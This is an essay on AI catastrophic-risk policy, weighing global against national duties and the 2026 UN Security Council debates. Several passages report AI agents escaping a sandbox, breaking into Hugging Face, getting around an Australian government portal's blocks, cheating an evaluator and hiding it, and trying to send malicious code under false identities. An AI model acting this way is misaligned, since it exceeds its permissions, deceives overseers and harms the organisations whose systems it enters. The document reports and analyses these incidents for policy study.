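# Whose Security AI Catastrophic-Risk Policy Protects, and How Responsibility Is Divided Among States

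## Risks that cross borders, and what "security" can refer to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models that write software, solve research problems and, as "agents", carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI, but a catastrophe could harm people anywhere. A state with such companies on its territory or under its jurisdiction is a developer state, and its safety rules affect many people who cannot vote there. This has led to a dispute about whose security those rules should protect and how states should divide the work of reducing the risk.

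### Two routes to catastrophe

Researchers usually separate misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, from loss of control. A model that can explain laboratory work or find weaknesses in software gives its user abilities that used to take years of training, so more people can attempt mass harm even if the number who want to does not grow. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, warned in its *Preliminary Report* that novices may come to use AI maliciously in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity.

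The evidence is strongest for cybersecurity. The Panel reports that new models tested in spring 2026 found software flaws that had survived decades of human review, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real programs, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, and developers at first restricted the strongest models to selected organisations for that purpose. The Panel wrote more cautiously about biological weapons, referring to potential assistance to private actors.

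Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the Panel, named three conditions that could bring it about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A goal is misaligned when it differs from what the developers intended. This can happen because training rewards measured results, and a system may learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. A weak system with such a goal is a nuisance, but a very capable one could hide what it is doing and resist being shut down. The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe case, but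 it did not take that uncertainty as a sign that future systems will stay controllable.

Misuse and loss of control cross borders differently. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only access to it, which they can get over the internet. Access is hardest to limit when a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that it runs on, because anyone can then download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it where the company cannot monitor it. Loss of control could begin inside a single laboratory, before the company has released anything, and spread through any networks the system can reach.

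### Who builds, and who is exposed

American institutions built 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions built 35, and those of all other countries built 13, according to figures gathered by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Both measures are rough, because the model count includes models well short of the frontier, where production is even more concentrated, and the computing figures omit clusters that their owners keep secret.

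Cost explains much of the concentration. Frontier development requires enormous computing power, large amounts of data and scarce engineers, and it has economies of scale. Access to today's best models also helps a company build the next ones, so latecomers fall further behind. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. The supply chain is a partial exception to the two-country picture. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips themselves; the Panel put the leading supplier's share at 80% or more at each of these steps. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments therefore have some leverage over frontier AI without hosting its main developers.

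Exposure is distributed differently. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Most of the world's servers run on Linux, so a flaw that a model finds in it is also present in hospitals and banks on every continent. An engineered pathogen would cross borders with its hosts. The Panel judged the global South disproportionately vulnerable because many poorer countries rely on foreign software and have little capacity to limit damage or recover from it. Safeguards also work less well in languages with little training data, and may not fit local patterns of abuse, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. That evidence concerns ordinary harms, though, and it is much harder to say how unequally a catastrophe would affect different countries.

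Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that concentration in two countries leaves the others "with a lot of questions". Two incidents that summer provided concrete examples of those questions.

### Hugging Face and the Australian health portal

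On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform hosts AI models and data for developers around the world, disclosed an intrusion into its production systems (Bailey, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, 2026). The company had established that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model powered it. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and compromised parts of the platform (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). According to Bailey, the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that no human had directed the individual steps, and that the agents had also cheated an evaluator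 and tried to hide it.

The damage was real but limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had entered real-world systems during testing, so the problem extended beyond OpenAI.

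In this case, the builder and the victim were both American firms, and one government had authority over both. The Australian incident was separate and happened earlier, on 18 June. OpenAI researchers had set an internal model to gather information on public spending on medicines. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its requests. The agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files, according to Anthony Albanese in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It also wrote files to an internal server. The portal held aggregate data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Compton (2026) in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*.

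Albanese objected most to how OpenAI notified Australia. The company emailed a department's public mailbox on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had reviewed activity involving several Australian departments and found that its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia was responsible for some of the delay, since the email reached the national cyber security centre only on 15 September and the prime minister's office several days after that.

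After learning of the intrusion, Australia's government closed the portal and moved the data, set up a taskforce, sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police, and promised to use the findings in planned legislation on AI standards. The decisions that might have prevented the intrusion, about how OpenAI trained the model and what it let the model access during internal work, were made by a company whose headquarters and staff are under American authority. The Australian government can set conditions for selling AI in Australia, but the agent that entered the portal was an internal research model and not a product on sale there.

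Neither incident came near a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. They matter as evidence because in both cases a failure inside one company became an emergency for another organisation, and in the second case for another country. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Its September press release also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase that leaves open whose security the collective would protect.

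### Security for whom?

In security studies, the person or thing to be kept safe is called the referent object. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival army is meant to protect the state, while a test of whether a chatbot encourages suicide is meant to protect the individual user. There are at least four answers to the question "security for whom?", and the Australian incident looks different under each.

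National security is the oldest meaning of the term. It refers to the security of the state, including its territory, institutions and capacity to govern. By this standard, an unauthorized agent on a government server is serious even if the files are unimportant. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, made roughly that point in Fortune's report when he called the data "not particularly sensitive" but the situation "fundamentally unacceptable".

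The United Nations Development Programme popularised the term human security in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. The report shifted attention from states to people, and from invasion to what more often ruins lives: hunger, disease, repression, crime and the loss of a livelihood. People can face these threats even when their state is secure. On this view, the Australian inquiry should first ask whether any patient lost privacy or care, and on the evidence so far none did. The mobile-money scam would rank above the Australian case, although no defence ministry would treat it as a threat to the nation.

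The idea of common security dates from the Cold War. The Palme Commission, an international group under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, argued in its 1982 report that neither nuclear bloc could make itself safe by gaining an advantage over the other. Each bloc's survival depended on the other's restraint, so they had to seek security together. The referent object is still the state, but the method of protecting it is different. Applied to AI, the argument would be that Americans cannot protect themselves from an accident in a Chinese laboratory by having better laboratories, and vice versa. That seems right for accidents and for misuse by third parties. It is less obviously right for a rival's deliberate military use of AI, where a lead may well protect the leader. Much of the disagreement over AI policy arises because people have different dangers in mind.

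Politicians often use the idea more loosely. The day after he disclosed the breach, Albanese urged the General Assembly to put differences aside and tackle problems such as AI together, as The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reported. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told UN News that no country can handle AI alone. Both were describing shared security, meaning protection that every state needs but none can achieve alone. Palme's version is more demanding because it requires adversaries to cooperate. In September 2026, the closest thing to it was probably a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

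The fourth answer takes humanity as a whole as the referent object, a position the political scientist Nathan Sears defended at length. Human security adds up harms to persons, so a thousand small harms can outweigh a large one. The security of humanity, by contrast, concerns the survival of the species or its civilisation, so a small chance of losing control over very capable systems can matter more than a great deal of ordinary damage. On this view, the Medicare breach is a minor harm but an important symptom, since an agent that gets around a block to finish a trivial task might do the same when more is at stake.

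### How AI becomes a security issue

Officials choose among these meanings, and the choice has effects. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes securitization theory, which the international-relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed with colleagues. In securitization, a political actor tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected. If the audience accepts this, the actor gains licence for steps that normal politics would resist, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Securitization succeeds if the audience is persuaded, whether or not the danger is real, and governments can abuse it.

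In the familiar form of securitization, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, is a state. An official who describes AI as a contest that the United States must win against a hostile power, and who asks for secrecy or special funds on that ground, is securitizing AI for the nation. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory with the term macrosecuritization, for cases in which many national and local security concerns are organised under a single global danger. The UN Secretary-General, speaking for no particular state, gave an example in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

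Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both forms in 25 texts by American government bodies, technical organisations and news media, coding each passage by theme. The technical organisations mostly, though not always, wrote of a threat to humanity. Government bodies were split between naming a threat, usually linked to an adversary, and describing a risk to manage through regulation. Passages coded for "adversary" overlapped 18 times with "militarization" and once with "regulation", while passages coded for "catastrophic" overlapped 19 times with "regulation" and never with "militarization". The numbers are small and they chose the texts themselves, so this pattern is only suggestive. It fits their argument that rivalry between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires, and their preference for treating AI as a risk to manage through conventional policy.

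A similar split appeared at the Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI spreads dangerous expertise and so falls within the Council's remit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was rejecting a particular way of deciding who handles the danger, and someone who shares his view can still think the danger is global.

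### Three separate questions

Debates about AI and security often conflate three questions: whom a rule protects, to whom a state owes the underlying duty, and who must carry it out. The answers can be three different parties. A babysitter, for example, looks after a child but owes that duty to the parents.

Suppose the US Congress required AI companies to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Because epidemics spread, the law would protect people in Lagos as well as in Los Angeles. But Congress might have passed it only to protect Americans, and then a Nigerian who benefited from it would have no grounds for complaint if Congress repealed it. Such a law protects foreigners only as long as their interests coincide with those of Americans. Their interests would not coincide if a rule kept AI agents out of American government systems only, since Australia's Medicare portal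 would be as open to those agents as before.

Albanese's complaint about late notice has force because it raises the question of whom the duty is owed to. He spoke as though OpenAI owed Australia a prompt warning, not merely as though one would have been useful. The incident does not settle whether the United States also owed Australia anything, under international law or on moral grounds.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a technical failure of alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight, which existing rules of company liability cover. The Panel's position is closer to theirs than this suggests, since its press release gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the difference in emphasis affects how the work is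 divided among states. If the fault is ordinary corporate negligence, courts and regulators in the developer state can do most of what is needed. If current training methods tend to produce agents that conceal their actions, liability law will not be enough, and somebody has to pay for research and outside scrutiny that no company has much reason to fund alone.

The exposed state also has to do some of the work. Marles conceded that the Medicare data had not been "behind a particularly high fence", and the Australian inquiry will examine why the country's agencies missed the intrusion until OpenAI reported it. Australia had a signals intelligence agency, a national cybersecurity coordinator and an AI safety institute to assign to the problem. According to UN trade and development figures that the Panel cited, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main international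 discussions of AI governance. Many of them would have had far less to call on if they had received an email like OpenAI's.

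## The view that the duty is owed to everyone

Albanese complained that a warning came late. Someone in Lagos or Lima could make a broader complaint, that a few companies abroad are risking her life without asking her. People who take this complaint seriously hold that whoever creates a catastrophic risk owes it to everyone threatened, wherever they live, to reduce that risk. Philosophers call this kind of view cosmopolitan because it makes a person's basic moral claims independent of nationality. It still allows people to favor their own, much as a father may spend all his money on his own children but must drive carefully past other people's.

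Defenders of this view argue from consent, from a right to a say, and from states' dependence on one another for safety. Speeches often merge these arguments, although they support different duties.

### Risk without consent

The argument from consent goes as follows:

1. Imposing a grave risk of death on people who have not consented wrongs them, wherever they live, unless one can justify it to them.
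2. Developing frontier AI imposes such a risk on people in every country.
3. Most of those people have not consented.
4. Developers therefore wrong them, unless they reduce the risk to a level that they can justify to the people who bear it.

The duty applies to companies first, since they create the risk. It extends to a developer state because the state could stop them but lets them continue.

People constantly impose small risks on strangers, as when pilots fly over houses or drivers pass pedestrians. If all of this required consent, one person could stop all air traffic by objecting. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people have a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to their advantage, as when drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to drive.

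Frontier AI fits this description only partly. Its benefits do cross borders. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council in September about a molecular discovery that might lead to new gene therapies. Such work might one day save lives anywhere, so delaying it could also lead to deaths. But a few firms decide how much risk to take and collect much of the profit, while a catastrophe could kill people who have never used a computer as well as the firms' shareholders.

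The strength of each person's complaint also depends on the size of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person would face about the same risk as on a car journey of a few hundred kilometres, which is hardly a grave wrong. With eight billion people, the expected death toll would still be 8,000. That is a good reason for caution, but it comes from adding up harms across people, each of whom would have only a minor complaint. If the chance were one in a hundred, every person would have a serious complaint. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001 set the maximum risk that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public at a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year.

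Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, and the UN's scientific panel gave no estimate. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, offered a partial answer on 23 September when he told the Security Council that the companies themselves "admit their products pose catastrophic risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A firm that publicly calls the risk grave can hardly claim it is too small to need anyone's agreement. This reply fails against a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible, and the argument then has to return to the evidence.

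Governments might be able to consent to AI risks on behalf of their citizens, as they already do for many other risks. A government may let nuclear-powered ships into its ports, for example, and its decision applies even to residents who voted against it. Some such arrangement is unavoidable, because requiring individual consent from eight billion people would give each of them a veto, even over safety measures.

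A government can consent to these risks only for its own people. Even if the United States approved a training run democratically, it would not have consented for Kenyans. A government that its people cannot remove has a weak claim to risk their lives, and it is doubtful that any government may accept a serious chance that its whole population dies. The 118 countries absent from the main discussions of AI governance have not consented by staying away. Nor do people consent by using chatbots. A nurse who asks one for a translation has accepted some terms of service, but that does not mean she has accepted the risks of the company's next model.

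The consent argument is therefore stronger when the risk is larger. Where it applies, it requires a justification that people abroad could accept, which would be hard to offer while doing little to reduce the risk.

### A say for those affected

The second argument starts from democracy. According to the all-affected principle, people whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applied to AI, the reasoning is:

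1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their vital interests.
2. Decisions about how to build and release frontier AI affect vital interests in every country.
3. A few companies, and at most a few governments, now make those decisions.
4. They therefore owe people elsewhere a say.

In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. The only safe course is to include everyone whom any available option might affect. Goodin accepted that this was impractical and considered substitutes, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or compensating those it harms. Other theorists avoid the problem by giving a vote only to people who must obey the resulting law, so someone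 in Nigeria would have no claim to a say in what the US Congress decides about AI.

Catastrophic risk is probably the easiest case for the all-affected principle. It is usually hard to separate affected people from unaffected ones, but catastrophic risk affects everyone. Someone can reject a global vote on interest rates and still think that a decision that might kill people on every continent is different. Goodin suggests compensation as a substitute for a vote, but it can't help the people a decision kills.

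The argument's weakness is that a right to a say doesn't guarantee safety, because people might use their say to choose more risk. A country with one doctor for every ten thousand people could reasonably accept a higher chance of disaster in return for getting medical AI ten years earlier. If most of the world felt that way, the argument would imply that developers should go faster. Those who use it to demand caution are assuming that most people would choose caution.

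Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of the argument at the Security Council. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should involve governments "accountable to the people they serve", according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). This concession is more limited than it appears, because the American government is accountable to Americans, and involving it alone would satisfy Altman's wording.

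António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further in his speech to the Council on 24 November. He said that most states, including many developing countries, have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he saw the underlying question as one of power, and of who will "pay the price" if it goes unchecked. He pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that Rein Tammsaar co-chairs, as a place where every country has a voice.

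### No state safe on its own

The third argument appeals to governments' own interests. Nathan Sears made a general version of it in his 2020 article on "existential security", which covered threats to human survival from all kinds of technology. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry set out his reasoning in *Existential security* (2023), a critical but respectful reply. Sears compared whom national security and human security each protect, which threats they put first and how they work. He concluded that neither suited dangers to humanity as a whole, because people can now cause destruction on a planetary scale but still organise protection country by country.

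For AI, the premises would be that a state must keep its people alive, that a loss of control in any country could kill them, and that no state can prevent a loss of control abroad alone. Each state therefore needs restraint from the others and has reason to offer it in return. This extends the Palme Commission's reasoning from two nuclear blocs to all states.

Governments find this argument the easiest to accept because it requires no altruism, but for that reason it does not show that they owe anything to foreigners. A government that cared only about its own citizens could accept every premise, cooperate while that protected them, and stop once it thought something else, such as a decisive lead over its rivals, would protect them better.

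States also depend on one another unequally. The United States and China each have reason to want the other to be careful, and both need chips from Taiwan, but neither needs much from Malawi. If the two powers made a deal based only on mutual need, Malawians would benefit if it prevented an accident, but the two powers would decide how much danger to leave in place. Any claim Malawians have to a part in that decision has to rest on the arguments from consent and from a right to a say.

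The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against an AI race, similarly derives universal rules from national duties. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), its president wrote that all countries must take four steps "if they want to protect their citizens." Each country must license AI companies, requiring them to guarantee control and safety before developing a system and again before releasing it. It must make companies liable for serious harm and their executives criminally liable. It must halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. It must also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

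Aguirre addressed these demands to every country, but their effect would differ between countries. Any government can close its market, though a small country may lose more by doing so than the company it shuts out. Only a developer state can order a halt or refuse permission to build a system. A halt that worked would protect people in every country, including those whose governments had done nothing. Most of Aguirre's programme therefore depends on a few developer states, and each state's duty to its own citizens does not explain why those few should act to protect anyone else.

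### Guterres, France and the Security Council

Guterres combined the arguments in several appeals in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September he told reporters that governments' first responsibility was to protect civilians from AI threats. This made national action essential, but global coordination was "also indispensable", he said, according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to contact one another, exchange information and agree on some guardrails, so that competition would not lower safety standards. The following week, in his farewell address to world leaders, he called for "responsible pacing" of the technology, as Aguirre reported.

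He was more specific in his speech of 24 November, Xinhua reported, asking for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He added that the countries with the greatest capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. He urged countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

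These appeals suggest two routes. Talks among the few most capable countries, whose restraint matters most, could start quickly. But in September Guterres also said that a future summit must have "everybody on board", including companies, scientists and civil society. An agreement among those few countries would fit the interdependence argument well but the all-affected argument poorly.

France tried to use the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea followed with a debate in September 2025. Those meetings covered a wide range of AI issues. France used its rotating presidency in September 2026 to call a meeting specifically on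 the safety of frontier models.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that serious accidents had happened that summer with models from companies that had promised to make them more secure. He described the attack on Hugging Face and a second group of cases in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. He argued that models were a real threat because they could act outside the limits their designers had set, and said France judged the risk grave enough for the Council to take up. He added that it would be naive to assume governments had heard about every incident.

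This is better evidence that the danger is serious than that it is international. An American company's models had broken into another American company, although Barrot called Hugging Face "Franco-American". The Australian case would have shown the international danger more clearly, but Albanese disclosed it to reporters in New York only while the Council was sitting. *La France appelle à un encadrement international renforcé de l’intelligence artificielle* (Kilani, 2026) reports that France's UN ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, told the Council in November that no state or company could act alone. This is the interdependence argument again, this time in support of an institution's authority.

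The strength of the case France needed depends on what it wanted the Council to do. Under the UN Charter, the Council may look into any situation that might lead to friction between states, so holding a meeting requires little justification. To impose binding measures, it must first find a threat to the peace. It can do this even when there is no aggressor, as it did for the Ebola outbreak in 2014. Making the same finding about the incidents of 2026, in which nobody died, would still be a large step.

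Much of the moral case came from Bengio's briefing. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him calling loss of control a danger that "none can contain alone". He said that agents built by leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to conceal cheating. A person who did the same would have committed crimes. Some ambassadors may have suspected the companies of exaggerating for publicity, but Bengio said that independent experts had validated the evidence. In its own reconstruction of the July attack, which Stanciuc cites, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

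Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' choices, and that they could slow down. If they could not, it would make little sense to blame them for racing. Bengio is right that each company could slow itself down, but it is less certain that one company could reduce the total risk that way, since a rival might overtake it. This is a reason for rules that bind all of them, and Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. According to Xinhua, he also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

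A year earlier, in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*, Bengio named loss of control, malicious use and the concentration of power as the main dangers. He named the same three in 2026, this time citing incidents.

Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged governments to write common rules within the UN. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), shows that the Council was far from agreeing. Russia's representative answered that each state should decide its own controls on AI. The United States, which like Russia can veto a Council resolution, rejected any move towards global governance.

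### Who speaks for humanity?

Some critics of this view share its concern for people in poorer and weaker countries. They fear that powerful states and organisations will claim to act for humanity as a way to rule others. Hobson and Corry argue that naming humanity as the thing to protect is already a political act. Europeans who spoke of humanity and civilisation often excluded the people they called savages. Speaking of a single "humanity" also hides the difference between those who produce extreme risks and those who suffer from them.

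Their second concern is securitization as a method. If leaders securitize a danger to the whole species, someone has to decide when the emergency has begun and what it permits, and on a planetary scale that would most likely be whoever is already strongest. They warn that the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They add that a response to a direct, near threat can end, but a risk is a standing possibility, so measures against it can spread and last. Their extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" argument, which in their view leads to worldwide surveillance and policing before any crime occurs.

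In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask who has been defining existential risk. They criticise the field's most influential school, which they call techno-utopian. It combines a hope of moving beyond human biology with the aim of maximising total well-being and a strong priority for the far future. Few people hold all three beliefs, and those who do are concentrated in a handful of elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from very rich donors. On this school's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. By the same logic, a permanent ban on the most advanced AI might also be a catastrophe, and someone could claim to protect humanity by building that AI.

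Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good. They consider it highly risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of humanity. They recommend considering a wider range of approaches, deliberating democratically, and cleanly separating the study of catastrophe from theories about what makes the future valuable.

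Defenders of a duty to everyone can accept much of this. They do not need the techno-utopian definition. If catastrophe means mass death, people with very different ideas of a good future can agree that it is bad, which is close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp recommend. Cremer and Kemp also demand that more people decide which risks are worth taking, which is nearly the all-affected principle. That demand is a reason not to let people in Oxford and San Francisco define the danger, and at least as strong a reason not to let AI companies decide how much of it everyone should bear.

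The abuses that concern Hobson and Corry mostly involve a claimed right to act on humanity's behalf in other people's countries, whereas a duty owed to everyone limits what the powerful may do. A rule that American and Chinese companies must test their models before release gives nobody the right to intervene in Malawi. But governments could easily move from accepting the duty to claiming the right. Once a loss of control anywhere is treated as everyone's concern, a strong state can present an attack on a rival's data centre, or a refusal to sell chips to a poor country, as a service to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that talk of catastrophe in American texts was associated with regulation, but this is only slightly reassuring, since governments may act differently in an emergency.

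Defenders of this view can also point out that power over AI is already concentrated. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", Xinhua reported. He meant that attackers may have better AI than the people defending against them, and that a handful of firms and states may have far more of it than anyone else. Bengio also listed concentration of power among his three threats, but the two men's remedies are in tension. Delangue wants more open-source AI so that more people have control over the technology, although nobody can recall a dangerous open model once it has been released. Bengio's licences would give governments a way to stop dangerous systems, but could also protect the companies that can afford to comply from competition.

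Existing institutions do not resolve this. The Security Council could in principle bind every country, but its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes. The United States and China can also each veto any rule aimed at their own companies. The Global Dialogue is open to every state but has no power to stop a training run.

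## The view that governments owe security first to their own citizens

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the Trump administration had a responsibility to ensure that AI "benefits all of our fellow citizens" and protects the next generation, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). People who share this view think each government should put its own citizens first when protecting people from dangerous AI, and that the world is safer when every government does so, though few of them think that foreigners don't matter at all.

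Most people accept a similar priority for citizens in other areas of policy. If a Kenyan health minister spent the country's vaccine budget on Peru, she would soon lose her job, and few Kenyans would think that unfair.

### Why citizens might come first

Defenders of the view often begin with accountability, because voters can remove a government that fails to protect them but have no such power over the Security Council. If a global AI authority approved a dangerous model, or banned a useful one because a powerful member disliked it, the people harmed would have no obvious way to remove those responsible. Kratsios told the Council that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Hobson and Corry also feared that the strong would rule in humanity's name, though they were not arguing that governments should put their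 own citizens first.

The strength of this argument depends on how accountable governments are. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described the US Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, which leaves many decisions to companies that nobody elected. China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Elected governments can also choose to work with other states. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*.

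Robert Goodin offered a deeper justification in a 1988 article on what is special about fellow citizens. He argued that everyone has duties to everyone else, but that people fulfil them better by dividing the work. If everyone on a crowded beach dives in to save a drowning swimmer, they get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard then has a special duty to the swimmers on that beach, even though their lives are worth no more than anyone else's. Goodin thought states have a similar duty to their own citizens.

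Goodin's reasoning fits many safety tasks. Australian officials are much better placed than American ones to secure the Medicare portal, just as a lifeguard can protect one beach without controlling what happens on the next. But when a danger starts in one country's laboratories and could reach every other country, the government best placed to prevent it is the one with authority over those laboratories. Goodin's reasoning would then give the United States the job of protecting Nigerians, as well as Americans, from American AI. Probably nobody has assigned it that job, and American voters would not reward it for doing the work. That explains why a government might neglect the duty, but it doesn't show that the government has no such duty.

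Goodin also noticed that states may treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. A state may conscript its citizens. By ordinary standards, it may also let a factory pollute their air even if it may not let the same fumes drift across the border. Citizens share in the factory's benefits and have some say over its rules, while people across the border do neither. So a state's special duty to help its own citizens does not permit it to endanger everyone else.

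Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that a state owes its members a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces those laws on them and claims to act in their name. No world government does this to everyone, so demands for equality apply only within a state. But Nagel thought that some duties hold everywhere, including the duties not to kill or enslave people and to give some help to those in desperate need. On his view, Americans might have a stronger claim than Kenyans to share in the profits of American AI, but no stronger claim to be protected from being killed by American companies.

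### A lead as protection

Some defenders add that leading in AI itself protects a country's citizens. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a few years. He argued that whoever had it first might gain a military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset, so Americans would be safer if the United States built it before China.

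He also thought that a lead would give a country time to work on safety. A country that was a year or two ahead could spend six months at the most dangerous stage checking that it controlled its systems, but a lead of a month or two would be too short for this.

This reasoning is most convincing for cyber-defence. The first organisations to get a very capable model can use it to repair software before attackers have a comparable one, and the repairs also help foreigners who run the same software. The reasoning works less well for loss of control, because a lead offers no protection from an accident at home, and the first serious accident may happen in the leading country. The extra time helps only if that country uses it to be cautious, which may be hard for a government that has told its voters that their survival depends on winning. A rival that believed it was about to lose its nuclear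 deterrent would also have a reason to attack before that happened.

### What American officials told the UN

In his 2025 speech, Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He called "so-called existential risk" one of several ideological fixations that stand in the way of progress, and said a good future depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations. He offered other countries secure American technology to build their own AI systems. He did not mention harm that American AI might cause abroad.

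The position changed little over the following year. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026), Kratsios recalled with approval that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was a little more open to cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to shape global norms by keeping its technological superiority and opposed frameworks from international bodies, but was talking with allies about responding together to some national security threats.

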